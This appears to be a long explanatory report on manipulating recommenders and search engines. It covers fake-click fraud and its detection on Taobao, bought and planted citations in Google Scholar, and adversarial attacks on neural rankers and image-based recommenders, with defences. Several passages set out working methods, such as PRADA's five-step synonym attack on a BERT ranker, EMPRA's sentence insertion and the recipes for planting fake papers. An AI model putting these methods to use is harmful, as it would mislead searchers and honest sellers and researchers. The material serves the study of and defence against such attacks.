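Sellers can also manipulate recommendations without writing reviews. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which groups of accounts click on both popular products and a weak one. The recommender then treats the products as related, as YouTube's did when given fake joint visits.

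In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a detector called GFDN on click data from Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba, where several of the researchers worked. GFDN treats the data as a network that links each customer to the products they clicked.

The first step is to find a core, the largest part of the network in which every customer and every product has at least a set number of links. Suppose three fake accounts each click on the same three popular products and one obscure lamp, and the core requires at least two links per customer and three per product. This removes shoppers who clicked on only one product and products clicked on by only one or two shoppers. The fake accounts and the lamp remain, but so do many active, honest shoppers.

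A core alone is therefore not proof of fraud. GFDN computes 11 cores, all requiring at least two products per customer, with the minimum number of customers per product ranging from one to 11. It records which cores each customer and product belongs to. A neural network combines this with other information, such as the number of purchases, and sorts customers into overlapping groups with similar behaviour. It then estimates the chance that each customer is a fraudster and that each click is fake.

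The cores contributed far more to the detector's performance than the groups did. Yu and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the larger dataset, the score was 0.95 for the full detector, 0.94 when its final step ignored the groups, and 0.69 without the cores.

The labels came from several sources. Taobao's experts examined some clicks by hand, which was accurate but expensive. They also reviewed suspicious clusters picked out by software, and the researchers labelled some of these clicks as attacks even when the experts were not fully convinced. The researchers also hired buyers and sellers to carry out attacks under agreed rules, so they knew those clicks were fake.

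Even so, about 96% of the 3.1 million customer-product links in the larger dataset had no label, as did about 86% of those in the smaller one, which was released for a detection competition. The researchers trained GFDN on 90% of the labelled links and tested it on the rest. In the table, precision is the share of flagged clicks that were labelled fake, and recall is the share of labelled fakes that the method caught.

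| Method | Larger dataset: precision | Larger dataset: recall | Competition dataset: precision | Competition dataset: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 48% | 100% | 39% | 62% |
| Best single core | 84% | 78% | 51% | 84% |
| GFDN | 93% | 98% | 62% | 88% |

GFDN did best overall on both datasets, but on the competition data more than a third of its alarms were wrong. A detector with that precision would be better for choosing cases to investigate than for punishing sellers automatically.

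The 93% precision is also unlikely to hold for all of Taobao's traffic. About 15% of the labelled clicks in the larger dataset were fake, but the share across all traffic is probably much lower. The published figures imply that GFDN wrongly flagged about 1.4% of genuine clicks. At that error rate, if only 1% of all clicks were fake, GFDN would flag about 980 fake clicks and 1,380 genuine ones in every 100,000, and its precision would fall to about 42%. The error rate could be lower in practice if most ordinary clicks are easier to recognise than the labelled ones.

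Yu and colleagues say that GFDN helps Taobao find more attacks at lower cost. They tested it offline on stored clicks from real customers and report no results from live use, such as how many weak products disappeared from recommendation lists or how many honest sellers complained.

### Suspicious behaviour without labels

Most services have even fewer labels than Taobao, but they can train a detector on invented attacks and then run it on real data. *Meet Trick with Trick* (2025) did this and found real accounts that behaved in suspiciously similar ways. Some appeared to be manipulating recommendations, but others seemed to be ordinary users. Families, club members or customers responding to the same sale might also behave alike.

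The invented attacks may also differ from real ones. In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues point to newer attacks that are harder to detect because they use few resources and imitate ordinary users. An operator who finds no suspicious groups therefore can't conclude that there are no attackers. With unlabelled data, nobody can calculate the share of fakes a detector misses, because that requires knowing the total number of fakes.

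The Facebook study is unusually valuable because the researchers had evidence from outside Amazon about which products had bought reviews, so they did not need a detector to find them. The hired attackers on Taobao served a similar purpose, but they tested the detector only on attacks that its designers had thought of.

### The US rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had already brought a case over fake Amazon reviews in 2019. In October 2024, a specific rule took effect. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it prohibits:

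- fake reviews, and reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience
- reviews by company insiders or their relatives who don't disclose the connection
- rewards that depend on a review being positive or negative
- suppressing negative reviews
- review websites that a company secretly controls or presents as independent
- misleading signs of influence on social media

The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. Refunding buyers only if they leave five stars, as the Amazon sellers did, would clearly fall under the ban on conditional rewards. The rule may not cover hidden clicks meant to change a shop's recommendations. Kelley Drye's *FTC Warns Companies of Potential Violations of the Consumer Review Rule* (2025) notes that it covers buying or selling fake followers and bot-generated views as indicators of social media influence.

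The FTC took its first public enforcement step under the rule on December 22, 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. The letters were based on consumer complaints and information from the companies, and were not findings that anyone had broken the rule. In August 2026, KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still described them as the FTC's first coordinated public warning and a sign that more enforcement would follow.

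The FTC has been less strict with Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one designed to generate consumer reviews. The agency withdrew its settlement with the company, a step that DLA Piper (2025) called exceptionally rare.

Enforcement against sellers may also be difficult because many are abroad. In the Amazon study, the researchers found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. Amazon has instead pursued some of the people who organise the trade. It reported taking legal action in 2023 against more than 150 "bad actors" in the United States, China and Europe who had tried to abuse its reviews.

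## Planted papers and citations in Google Scholar

Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for academic papers, treats citations as a sign of quality, much as marketplaces treat sales and good reviews. According to its *Publisher Support* page, a paper's rank depends in large part on how many other works cite it. A planted paper can appear in search results, which makes it a case of corpus poisoning, and it can also raise the rank of the papers it cites.

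### How papers get into Google Scholar

People choose what goes into a curated database. An independent board selects the journals for Elsevier's Scopus, and each journal's editors and reviewers select the papers. Clarivate's Web of Science also covers selected journals.

Google Scholar instead uses crawlers, programs that follow links and collect files, and admits papers largely on technical criteria. According to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, individual authors should put a PDF on their own website, with the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a list of references at the end, and the crawler should find it within several weeks. A site must consist mainly of scholarly articles, but the guidelines don't mention any check on whether a paper is sound or its author exists. Software also reads the reference lists, and nobody corrects its mistakes by hand.

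Google Scholar groups versions of a paper, such as a preprint (a draft posted online before peer review) and the journal article, and adds their citations together. This helps honest authors whose early drafts attracted citations, but a manipulator can exploit mistakes in the grouping. If the software groups an altered copy with the original, readers may download the altered copy. If it treats a copy as a new paper, the same work appears twice in the results.

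### Hidden words, altered copies and nonsense papers

In *Academic search engine spam and Google Scholar's resilience against it*, Beel and Gipp (2010) tested these weaknesses on the live service for about a year, mostly with their own papers.

| Manipulation | What Google Scholar indexed | Effect on search |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible words in a new conference paper | The paper and its invisible words | Searches for those words could find the paper |
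| Extra keywords in copies of published papers | The copies and the keywords in their text, but not those in the files' metadata | Searches for the added words could find the papers |
| Extra references in copies of published papers | All the added references | The cited papers gained citations and rose in rank |
| An advertisement in a copy of a published paper | The copy, as a version of the original | The copy became the main download link |
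| Six nonsense papers on an invented researcher's website | None at first, then one after the researchers also uploaded it to Academia.edu | The real paper it cited rose in rank |
| Fourteen nonsense papers published as a book | All fourteen | About a hundred cited papers gained citations and rose in rank |
| A published paper with a new title and some new references | The copy, as a separate paper | Two entries appeared instead of one |

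Beel and Gipp called this a proof of concept. They did not report the papers' positions before and after, so it is unclear how far a typical paper rose. They showed that searches could find a paper by its hidden words, but did not measure whether those words improved its rank.

The invisible words were in white type or behind the visible text. Peer review missed them, and the engineering society IEEE published the paper in its digital library. The added references should have been easier to catch, because some pointed to papers newer than the one that supposedly cited them.

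The nonsense papers came from SCIgen, a program that strings together computer science jargon. Google's ordinary web search found the invented researcher's website within three weeks, but Google Scholar did not index the papers on it. After Beel and Gipp uploaded one of them to Academia.edu, a site where academics share papers, Google Scholar indexed both that copy and the one on the website. They inferred that Google Scholar rated some sites as more trustworthy than others, and that it would accept copies of a paper from other sites once it had found the paper on a trusted one. Their files on ResearchGate, a similar site, were not indexed, although ResearchGate later became a common route for fake papers.

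The advertisement worked because Google Scholar tended to put the newest file first. Its stated policy is to make the publisher's version the main one, which should prevent the trick whenever the crawler can read that version. No one appears to have published a full repeat of these tests on the current service. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), a paper about fraud in scientific publishing, describes authors still adding references in white type, which readers can't see but software counts.

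### Two invented authors

Many of the later cases involve the h-index, a common measure of a researcher's influence. It is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. If someone generates 100 papers and each cites all 100, every paper has 100 citations and their h-index is 100.

In *One of the great stars in the scientific firmament* (2010), Labbé described planting fake papers in Google Scholar to inflate the citation counts of an invented computer scientist, Ike Antkare. He generated the papers with a modified version of SCIgen. A tool that calculated rankings from Google Scholar's data then gave Antkare an h-index of 94 and ranked him 21st among the most highly cited scientists, ahead of Einstein, who was 36th with an h-index of 84.

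According to Labbé, Google Scholar accepted a paper only if it cited something already in the index. Labbé therefore wrote one extra document that cited real papers, and made all the fake papers cite it.

Antkare's citations all came from Antkare, so a filter for self-citations would have removed them. In 2012, Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, researchers at two Spanish universities, used an invented author to cite real people. For *The Google Scholar Experiment*, they copied text from their research group's website, translated it with Google Translate and split it into six documents under the invented author's name. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of the group, for a total of 774 false citations. They put the documents on the University of Granada's website on April 17, and Google Scholar indexed them on May 12.

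| Researcher | Citations before and after | h-index before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Delgado López-Cózar | 862 → 1,297 | 15 → 17 |
| Torres-Salinas | 227 → 416 | 9 → 11 |
| Robinson-García | 4 → 29 | 1 → 4 |

The totals may include a few real citations from the same period. Robinson-García, who had the fewest citations, gained the most in relative terms. Six extra citations per paper had less effect on the others' h-indexes, because they mattered only for papers just below the threshold.

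The false citations also raised the citation counts of 47 researchers, including co-authors outside the group, and 51 journals. The experimenters calculated that one journal would have climbed from 20th to 5th in Google's ranking of Spanish-language journals, but Google did not update that ranking during the experiment.

They did not check search positions. The cited papers probably rose, as in Beel and Gipp's tests, but nobody knows how far. Google does not publish its rules in enough detail to explain why Google Scholar accepted these documents from a university website when it had rejected Beel and Gipp's nonsense papers from another one.

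### Citations for sale

In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) investigated whether researchers could buy citations. They first asked academics at ten top universities how they judge job candidates. Most respondents considered citation counts, and over 60% of those who did got the counts mainly from Google Scholar. But only 574 of more than 30,000 people replied, so these figures are a rough guide at best.

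The researchers then invented an author and used ChatGPT to write 20 articles on fake news that cited only each other. Three preprint servers accepted the articles, and Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations, making them the 36th most cited person in the "fake news" field. Google Scholar also created entries for papers that did not exist because they appeared in the articles' reference lists.

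Finally, they bought 50 citations for this author from a company. Techdirt's *Is Your Google Scholar Profile Looking A Bit Empty?* reports that the citations cost $300, with a delivery time of 40 days. They came from five papers, four of them in one special issue of a journal that mostly covers chemistry. Two of the papers mentioned none of the works in their reference lists in the text. The same papers cited other people in bulk, which suggests that the company served several customers at once. *Scientific Reports* published the final version of the study in 2025 as *Citation manipulation through citation mills and pre-print servers*.

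Other citation sellers do not need a journal. In *Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry*, Richardson (2024) followed up an advertisement from a company whose clients had apparently bought between 50 and 500 citations each. Many of these citations came from computer-generated mathematics papers on ResearchGate with authors such as Pythagoras and Galileo. To show how easy this was, Richardson and Nick Wise generated 12 papers credited to Larry, Richardson's grandmother's cat, and 12 more that cited them. After about an hour of work and a wait of about two weeks, Larry had 132 citations and an h-index of 11.

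In April 2025, another seller offered 100 citations for $300. Richardson (2025), in *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*, looked at the profile of an apparent client, whose citations had risen from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Many of the citations came from two fake journals, which reached Google Scholar through PhilPapers, an index of philosophy papers. One of their articles was dated 2015 but discussed ChatGPT, which came out in 2022. Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, also cited articles from these journals.

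Two 2026 investigations show that the trade has continued. Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious ResearchGate accounts and estimated that about 1,000 of them served to boost citations. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author received 224 of their 436 citations from such groups, and another received 22 of 27.

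A collection of almost 35,000 physics papers contained 309 such groups, or about 0.9 per 100 papers, compared with 8 per 100 in the ResearchGate data. But the study captured only about a quarter of the ResearchGate references, so some lists that looked identical may have differed in the missing part. The physics data has a similar gap because it leaves out references to papers outside the collection. The study also counted citations on ResearchGate, not on Google Scholar.

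The other investigation began when the data scientist Elle O'Brien found on Google Scholar what looked like a reworded copy of a preprint O'Brien had co-written. According to The Scientist's *Fake Authors, Real Citations*, the copy's six listed authors did not exist, and its reference list included many irrelevant papers. O'Brien's co-authors found 15 similar fakes on the preprint server SSRN that all cited the same conference paper. Its author denied involvement and had asked SSRN to remove the fakes. A citation count alone cannot show who is responsible, because anyone can plant citations to another person's work, even to discredit them.

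In most of these cases, the goal was apparently to make a profile look better, and any rise in the search results was a side effect. This could still affect readers, because the cited papers may displace better ones in the results. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

### AI-written papers that search brings to light

Search engines also show bad papers that nobody planted to manipulate them. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, looked for papers containing either of two stock phrases from ChatGPT, one about the date of its last knowledge update and the other about its lack of real-time data. The researchers read the 227 papers they found and judged that 139 involved undisclosed and potentially deceptive use of ChatGPT or a similar tool.

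Of the 139 papers, 89 were in journals outside the main indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. The researchers classed 57% as being on policy-relevant subjects: 32 on computing, 27 on the environment and 20 on health. If computing is not counted as policy-relevant, the share falls to 34%. The 20 health papers appeared at 46 web addresses and the 27 environmental papers at 56, so removing one copy would often leave others online.

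The researchers warn of "evidence hacking", a coordinated effort to manipulate the evidence that society relies on. Their data does not show that anyone has used these papers for this. Many authors may just have wanted another publication, and a careful manipulator would be unlikely to leave ChatGPT's stock phrases in the text. The sample also cannot show how common such papers are, or how high they rank when someone searches for a topic instead of a telltale phrase.

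Language models also invent references, and *GhostCite* (2026) warns that these distort citation networks and the measures that rely on them. Google Scholar created entries for nonexistent papers in the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, so it could presumably do the same for a reference that a chatbot made up by accident. Some errors involve no false documents. Times Higher Education's *Google Scholar's citation errors skew h-index leaderboards* (2025) reported that automated attribution had mistakenly credited academics with thousands of citations, putting them at the top of the rankings in their fields.

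### What curated indexes block and what they lose

Ibrahim and colleagues compared five authors who had highly suspicious profiles with similar authors who did not. In the year each author's citations peaked, Scopus listed on average 96% fewer citations than Google Scholar for the suspicious authors and 43% fewer for the others.

Curation therefore removed nearly all the suspicious authors' citations, but also more than two-fifths of ordinary researchers' citations. Both percentages come from a small comparison, so they may not hold for academics in general. Some of the lost citations were probably from theses, preprints and other work outside the selected journals. Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues note that Google Scholar covers languages and fields that Web of Science represented poorly, and that its coverage is especially valuable in the social sciences and humanities. Computer scientists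 can also lose citations because they publish much of their work at conferences.

Indexes that select their journals don't count citations from a PDF that someone has just uploaded. Richardson found no evidence that the company in the 2024 advertisement had raised its clients' Scopus counts. But selection does not help when an approved journal publishes a bad paper. The apparent client in the 2025 case also had irrelevant citations from Web of Science journals, including some from the largest publishers.

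A search engine could keep its broad coverage and let readers filter the results. The GPT study recommends filters for peer-reviewed work and indexed journals, but Google Scholar offered neither filter. No published test appears to measure how many planted papers such filters would hide or how many readers would use them.

### Detecting copies and bulk citations

Beel and Gipp thought Google Scholar recognised duplicates by title alone, since it treated an old paper with a new title as a new paper. They suggested also comparing the text, and counting only the references in the publisher's version. Comparing text would catch their copy, which had the same body text as the original, but would be less reliable against the reworded preprints of 2026. O'Brien's co-authors found the originals of those preprints by searching for distinctive terms that a language model would be unlikely to change,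 which works for a few papers but is slow for a whole index.

Another approach is to look for unusual citation patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a researcher at least n times. Successful researchers can also score highly, so they multiplied the index by the share of the researcher's citations that come from those papers. If 40 papers each cite a researcher at least 40 times and together supply 10% of the researcher's citations, the adjusted score is 40 × 0.10 = 4.

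In a database of over 200 million papers, 485 scientists scored 5 or more on the index, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2. Four scientists previously involved in public scandals all scored above 5. These four cases are too few to estimate how many manipulators the index would miss or how many honest researchers it would flag. Someone who buys only a few citations would probably not stand out. ALPSP, an association of scholarly publishers, notes in *Citation manipulation is on the rise* that bought citations are harder to identify than invented references because they often look like normal scholarly activity.

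### Removal and retraction

The Granada researchers announced their experiment on May 29, 2012. Within two days Google had deleted the six fake documents, and it also suspended the researchers' profiles for some weeks. An earlier test document that they had not mentioned stayed in the index longer, so Google was apparently reacting to the announcement and had not detected the fakes itself.

Google removed Larry the cat's papers and citations from Google Scholar within a week of Richardson's blog post in July 2024. The same post had described the fake papers citing the company's paying clients, but Richardson reported in May 2025, about ten months later, that those papers were still there. According to Google Scholar's guidelines, updates to papers already in the index usually take six to nine months.

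Other services acted more consistently. PhilPapers removed every article from the two fake journals soon after Richardson wrote about them, and SSRN removed all 15 fakes that cited the conference paper. But deleting a paper at its source may not remove its citations from Google Scholar. When Authorea, one of the preprint servers in the test by Ibrahim and colleagues, deleted the ChatGPT articles, Google Scholar continued to count their references. About a third of the articles citing the five suspicious authors had also vanished from their original sites, but Google Scholar still counted their citations. Google does not appear to publish figures on how many papers it removes, how quickly it acts or how many complaints it rejects.

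Retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, helps only if readers learn about it. *Dissemination of Scientific Fake News* examined articles retracted for fabricated data and found that Google Scholar usually ranked the original above any link showing the retraction. May (2025) warns in library guidance that Google Scholar does not consistently label retracted articles.

Some library tools handle retractions better. According to Retraction Watch's *'A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing'* (2024), BrowZine and LibKey can show a retraction in the library's own search results, and the reference managers Zotero and EndNote can flag a saved paper if a journal retracts it later. None of these tools catches every retraction. They also offer little protection against a fake PDF on ResearchGate, because no journal published it, so none can retract it.

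## Small changes to text and images that raise a document's rank

The planted papers in Google Scholar were new documents. Someone whose page, abstract or product listing is already in an index can instead change it so that it ranks higher. The oldest way to do this is keyword stuffing, which exploits how traditional search engines match words. In BM25, the best-known matching formula, a query word that appears n times in a document of average length typically adds

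2.2 × n ÷ (n + 1.2)

to the document's score, multiplied by a weight that is higher for rarer words. One appearance adds 1, five add about 1.8, and no amount of repetition adds more than 2.2. Stuffing therefore brings little after the first few repetitions, and it produces text that readers and spam filters easily recognise. Making the words invisible, as some authors of scholarly papers have done, hides them only from readers.

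A neural ranker learns from examples which documents answer which queries, so it can give a high score to a document that expresses the right idea in words other than the query's. This gives an attacker many more changes to try. Replacing an ordinary word with a near-synonym can raise the score while the text still reads naturally, and a filter that looks for repeated query words won't detect the change.

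### PRADA: replacing words with near-synonyms

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, attacked a neural ranker without seeing its parameters or even its scores. Their attacker sees only the order of the results, as an ordinary user would. The ranker was a version of BERT, a language model from Google, trained to rank search results. The attack has five steps:

1. Send the ranker many queries and record the order of the results. Treat the first result for each query as relevant and the rest as irrelevant, and train a substitute model on these labels.
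2. Use the substitute to find the words in the target document that most affect its rank.
3. Calculate how the embedding of each of these words would have to change for the document to rise.
4. For each word, list near-synonyms and pick the one whose embedding best fits that change.
5. Put the new word into the document and check its rank with the real ranker. Keep the word if the document has risen, and otherwise restore the original.

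Steps 2 and 3 use a measure of how far the document is from beating its rivals:

L = Σ max(0, 1 − f(q, d) + f(q, d′))

f(q, d) is the substitute's score for the target document d on query q, and the sum runs over the other documents d′ in the list. If the target scores 2.0 and another document scores 2.5, that document adds 1.5 to L. It adds nothing if the target's score is at least one point higher than its own. A word is influential if a small change in its embedding would change L a lot.

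The researchers tested the PRADA attack offline on two versions of MS MARCO, a public dataset of web texts and search queries. One version contains 3.2 million documents and the other 8.8 million short passages. For each of 200 queries per version, they attacked nine texts ranked between 11th and 100th. PRADA could change at most 50 words in a document or 20 in a passage. They compared it with a simple form of keyword stuffing that overwrites a stretch of text with words from the query.

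| Method | Documents that rose | Words changed | Passages that rose | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% | 4.0% | 91.4% | 7.8% |
| Repeating query words | 93.1% | 12.8% | 99.5% | 24.0% |

PRADA changed about 15 words in a typical document. Simple keyword stuffing raised rankings nearly as well for documents and better for passages, so the neural ranker was still vulnerable to this old technique. PRADA's main advantage is that people and filters are less likely to notice its changes.

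Three people judged a mixture of original and altered documents. They considered 88% of the originals, 85% of PRADA's versions and 6% of the stuffed ones to be unaltered. They also scored how well each altered version kept the original's meaning, from 0 to 2. PRADA averaged 1.37 and stuffing averaged 0.43. A score of 1 meant that the text had kept only part of the meaning, so many of PRADA's synonyms probably weren't close enough in meaning to the words they replaced.

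PRADA still raised the rank of 86.1% of documents when it chose which words to replace at random instead of by influence, but only 39.6% when it skipped both the synonym list and the rank check. The attack therefore seems to depend less on which words it replaces than on trying plausible replacements and keeping those that work.

### EMPRA and a stricter measure of success

PRADA counts any rise in rank as a success, however small. Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *EMPRA*, also counted how many passages reached the top ten. Their attack adds a sentence instead of replacing words. It takes a sentence from the target passage and shifts its embedding towards the query or the top-ranked passage. It then turns the new embedding back into text, producing a sentence partly about the original subject and partly about the query. It tries each new sentence at every position in the passage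 and picks the combination that best balances relevance and fluency.

The researchers used 1,000 MS MARCO queries and attacked ten passages for each. Five ranked between 51st and 100th, and five were at the very end of a list of 1,000. They tested several other methods on the same passages, including asking GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, to rewrite each passage so that it would rank higher.

| Method | Top ten, from 51st–100th | Top ten, from 996th–1,000th |
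|---|---|---|
| EMPRA | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| Pasting the query at the start | 86.9% | 47.8% |
| Rewriting by GPT-4 | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| PRADA | 3.5% | 0% |

PRADA still raised 77.9% of the passages from the first group, but the average gain across the whole group was only 23 places, and most of the passages stayed at ranks where few users would look. EMPRA did far better, though it beat pasting the query into the passage by less than nine percentage points.

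In one example, a passage about prenatal vitamins ranked 91st for a question about whether anyone can take them. PRADA raised it to 49th by changing a health care "provider" to a "purveyor" and "minerals" to "metallurgical". EMPRA raised it to first by adding an opening sentence with the claim that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy. Pasting the question into the passage also put it first. An added sentence can introduce medical advice that the original author never gave, but neither study measured whether such changes misled readers.

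EMPRA's human judgements are weaker evidence than PRADA's. Two people judged 32 passages for each method and thought 59% of EMPRA's versions looked normal, compared with 50% of the originals. Because they suspected half of the genuine passages, their judgements cannot show that the attack is hard to notice.

### What a fixed list of candidates leaves out

Both studies tested only the ranking stage. For each query, a traditional method such as BM25 chose 100 or 1,000 candidates, and the neural ranker then ordered them. The researchers altered a candidate and ranked the same list again, so the altered text remained a candidate regardless of the change.

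In a full search engine, the first stage would also process the altered text. If PRADA replaces a word that appears in the query, BM25 loses a match and may no longer retrieve the document. EMPRA's added sentences resemble the query, so they would probably help at this stage. Testing on the fixed list therefore likely favors PRADA over EMPRA.

Even the "hard" passages in the EMPRA test already ranked near the top, since 1,000th place out of 8.8 million is in the top 0.012%. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker could promote a page that has almost nothing to do with the query. Planting whole passages designed for retrieval is a different attack from making small changes to existing ones.

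Search engines also use signals that these experiments left out, such as links from other sites, and they take time to index changes. PRADA needs the new rank after each replacement. In the experiments it was available immediately, but Google Scholar usually takes six to nine months to update papers it already includes. Testing 50 words there one at a time would take at least 25 years. A real attacker would have to rely mostly on the substitute model or attack a service that updates much faster.

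### Altered product pictures

Some recommenders use pictures to deal with new items that nobody has rated or bought. They turn the picture into an embedding and recommend the item to people who liked things that look similar. Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tested whether a dishonest seller could exploit this. In one of the recommenders they attacked, the predicted preference of user u for item i is

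p(u,i) = θ(u) · Φ(X(i))

where θ(u) is the user's embedding, X(i) is the picture, and Φ is the neural network that turns the picture into an embedding. The seller controls X(i), and for a new item nothing else in the formula counts in its favour.

They tested three attackers. The "insider" knows every user's embedding and changes the pixels to raise the predicted preference across all users. The "expert" knows only the network Φ and chooses a popular product as a "hook". The attack then looks for a small change δ to the picture that minimises

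‖Φ(X + δ) − Φ(X_hook)‖

so that to the recommender, a pair of shoes looks like a best-selling pair of jeans. In the main tests, no pixel could change by more than 32 of the 255 brightness steps, which can leave visible marks. The third attacker knows nothing about the system and just pastes a picture of the hook into the corner of the product photo, with a caption such as "match your jeans". A shopper would probably take this for ordinary advertising.

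The offline tests used men's clothing from Amazon and second-hand fashion from Tradesy.com, each with about 34,000 users. Before the attack, a new item appeared in the top five for an average of 35 users. The insider attack raised this to over 20,000, but that figure is mainly useful as an upper limit, since few sellers could obtain every user's embedding. The pasted-picture attack is more realistic, and on one recommender it put new Amazon items in the top five for 582 users, or about 1.7%.

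The attack's success depends on the choice of hook. On Tradesy.com the hook was a grey coat that rarely ranked in any user's top five, so imitating it could not help much. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) found that attackers did better when they knew one item that all the target users had in their histories. The segment attack on horror fans relied on similar knowledge.

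These tests have a limitation similar to that of the fixed candidate list. Liu and Larson added the new item to every user's 1,000 candidates before ranking them. A real platform might try a new item on far fewer users, which would reduce its reach.

### Would this work on book covers?

Book covers are a comparable input. A publisher or self-published author supplies the cover, and a recommender could use it to predict who might like a new book that has no loans or ratings. The attack would have no effect on a "readers also borrowed" list that uses only loan records.

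Liu and Larson tested clothing, so their figures do not show what would happen with books. Covers of short videos are a closer comparison. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested video covers on MicroLens-100K, an offline dataset, and simulated how a platform compresses, resizes and crops each upload. They measured reach as the share of a target audience whose top 500 included the video. An attack that changed pixels using full knowledge of the model reached 91.5% of that audience before this processing and 0.6% after it.

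Visible changes survived. The attacker could add a caption or sticker to the cover, change its colours, crop it and add three hashtags to the title. The best combination moved a new video up by an average of 32 percentile points, or 3,200 places in a catalogue of 10,000. Reach rose from 1.5% to 15.2%, although a place in the top 500 is still far from a recommendation that most people would see. Captions and hashtags made of random words raised the video by 25.7 points, so most of the gain came from making visible edits, whatever they meant.

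Liu and Larson, by contrast, found that compressing images did not remove the danger. The studies used different attacks, and the video platform's processing was probably harsher. A library catalogue that shrinks covers to thumbnails may well destroy fine pixel changes, but a cover designed to look like a bestseller's would still resemble one. Publishers already design covers that way, so it would be hard to distinguish manipulation from ordinary marketing.

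### Training on altered examples

To apply adversarial training to a text ranker, an operator would alter irrelevant documents as an attacker might, then train the ranker to keep them below the relevant ones. The short-video study gives the clearest figures on the drawbacks of such training, since its recommender uses titles as well as covers.

Wang and colleagues compared three methods. AMR shifts the picture's embedding during training. UAT-MC, from *Band Together* (2026), shifts the picture and text embeddings together. The researchers designed the third method, "strategic training", which uses realistic edits and every few rounds picks the ones that currently fool the model most. They tested all three against edits with keywords and fonts that had not appeared in training. Gains are in percentile points, and NDCG@10 is the accuracy score for the top ten.

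| Training | Gain from the main attack | Gain from unfamiliar edits | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29.2 | 17.9 | 0.0475 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 18.9 | 0.0304 |
| UAT-MC | 16.5 | 19.5 | 0.0413 |
| Strategic training | 16.4 | 10.0 | 0.0409 |

AMR almost eliminated the main attack, but it reduced the recommender's accuracy by 36% and gave no protection when the attacker changed keywords and fonts. An operator who had tested only the main attack would have thought AMR was the best of the three defenses. Strategic training partly protected against both kinds of edit but still reduced accuracy by about 14%.

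Some designs also lower the rank of honest creators' videos. In tests where creators repeated a video's own title on its cover, the video's rank fell by about 10 points under ordinary training and 7 under strategic training. It fell by almost 40 points in a version that penalised only edits that raised the score, because the model had learned to mark down any edited cover.

### Guarantees against word changes

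Adversarial training offers no promise about attacks that nobody has tried. Certified robustness does, within a stated limit. One common way to get a guarantee is randomised smoothing, in which the ranker scores many randomly changed versions of a document and averages the results. A simple form keeps only a random sample of the words in each version. If the attacker has changed r of the document's n words, and each version keeps k words, the chance that a version contains none of the changed words is

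C(n − r, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. A version without any changed words gets the same score as before. If scores run from 0 to 1, the average score therefore cannot move by more than 1 minus this chance, whichever words the attacker picks.

Suppose a document has 400 words and the attacker changes 15, about as many as PRADA did. If each version keeps 40 words, the chance that it contains none of the changed words is 0.20, so the score could move by as much as 0.80 and the guarantee is almost useless. If each version keeps only four words, the score can move by at most 0.14. A document that trails tenth place by more than that cannot enter the top ten, as long as its rivals stay the same. But four random words carry very little information about a document, so the strong guarantee comes with poor ranking. The ranker also has to score every document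 many times instead of once.

The limit covers only replaced words. A guarantee of this kind would not apply to EMPRA, which adds a sentence, or to pasting the query into the document, which also adds text.

Wang and colleagues instead designed their recommender to limit the effect of any change to a new video's cover or title, including changes that nobody has thought of yet. It scores the video mainly from the footage, with any text in the frames masked, and the cover and title can add only a small, fixed maximum. This cut the attack's gain by 81% and lowered overall accuracy by no more than 4%. Recommendations of new videos improved. The share of relevant videos that reached the top 100 rose from 11% to 17%, apparently because covers and titles had been distorting the recommender's scores even without an attack.

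An attacker could respond by changing the footage. When the researchers replaced half of a video with footage from a popular one, a recommender that used only footage moved it up by 23.6 points, compared with 9.8 for the undefended recommender. They considered this a good sign because the system should respond to real changes in content. But an attacker could exploit the same response by copying footage, though this would take more effort than adding a few hashtags.

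### Detecting altered documents

A detector looks for suspicious text without changing the ranker. Wu and colleagues ran an established spam detector on their altered documents. At its most sensitive setting, it caught 99.4% of the stuffed documents but only 19.2% of those altered by PRADA. They did not report how many genuine pages that setting would flag.

Bigdeli and colleagues used a language model trained to recognise unacceptable English. They gave it 32 passages from each method, and the published shares correspond to these numbers:

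| Passages | Flagged, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| PRADA | 22 |
| Query pasted at the start | 17 |
| EMPRA | 9 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 5 |
| Unaltered originals | 7 |

The detector flagged GPT-4's versions less often than genuine passages, and it flagged EMPRA's only slightly more often. Removing everything it flagged would do more harm than good. If it wrongly flagged a fifth of genuine passages, an index of 8.8 million would lose almost 1.8 million of them.

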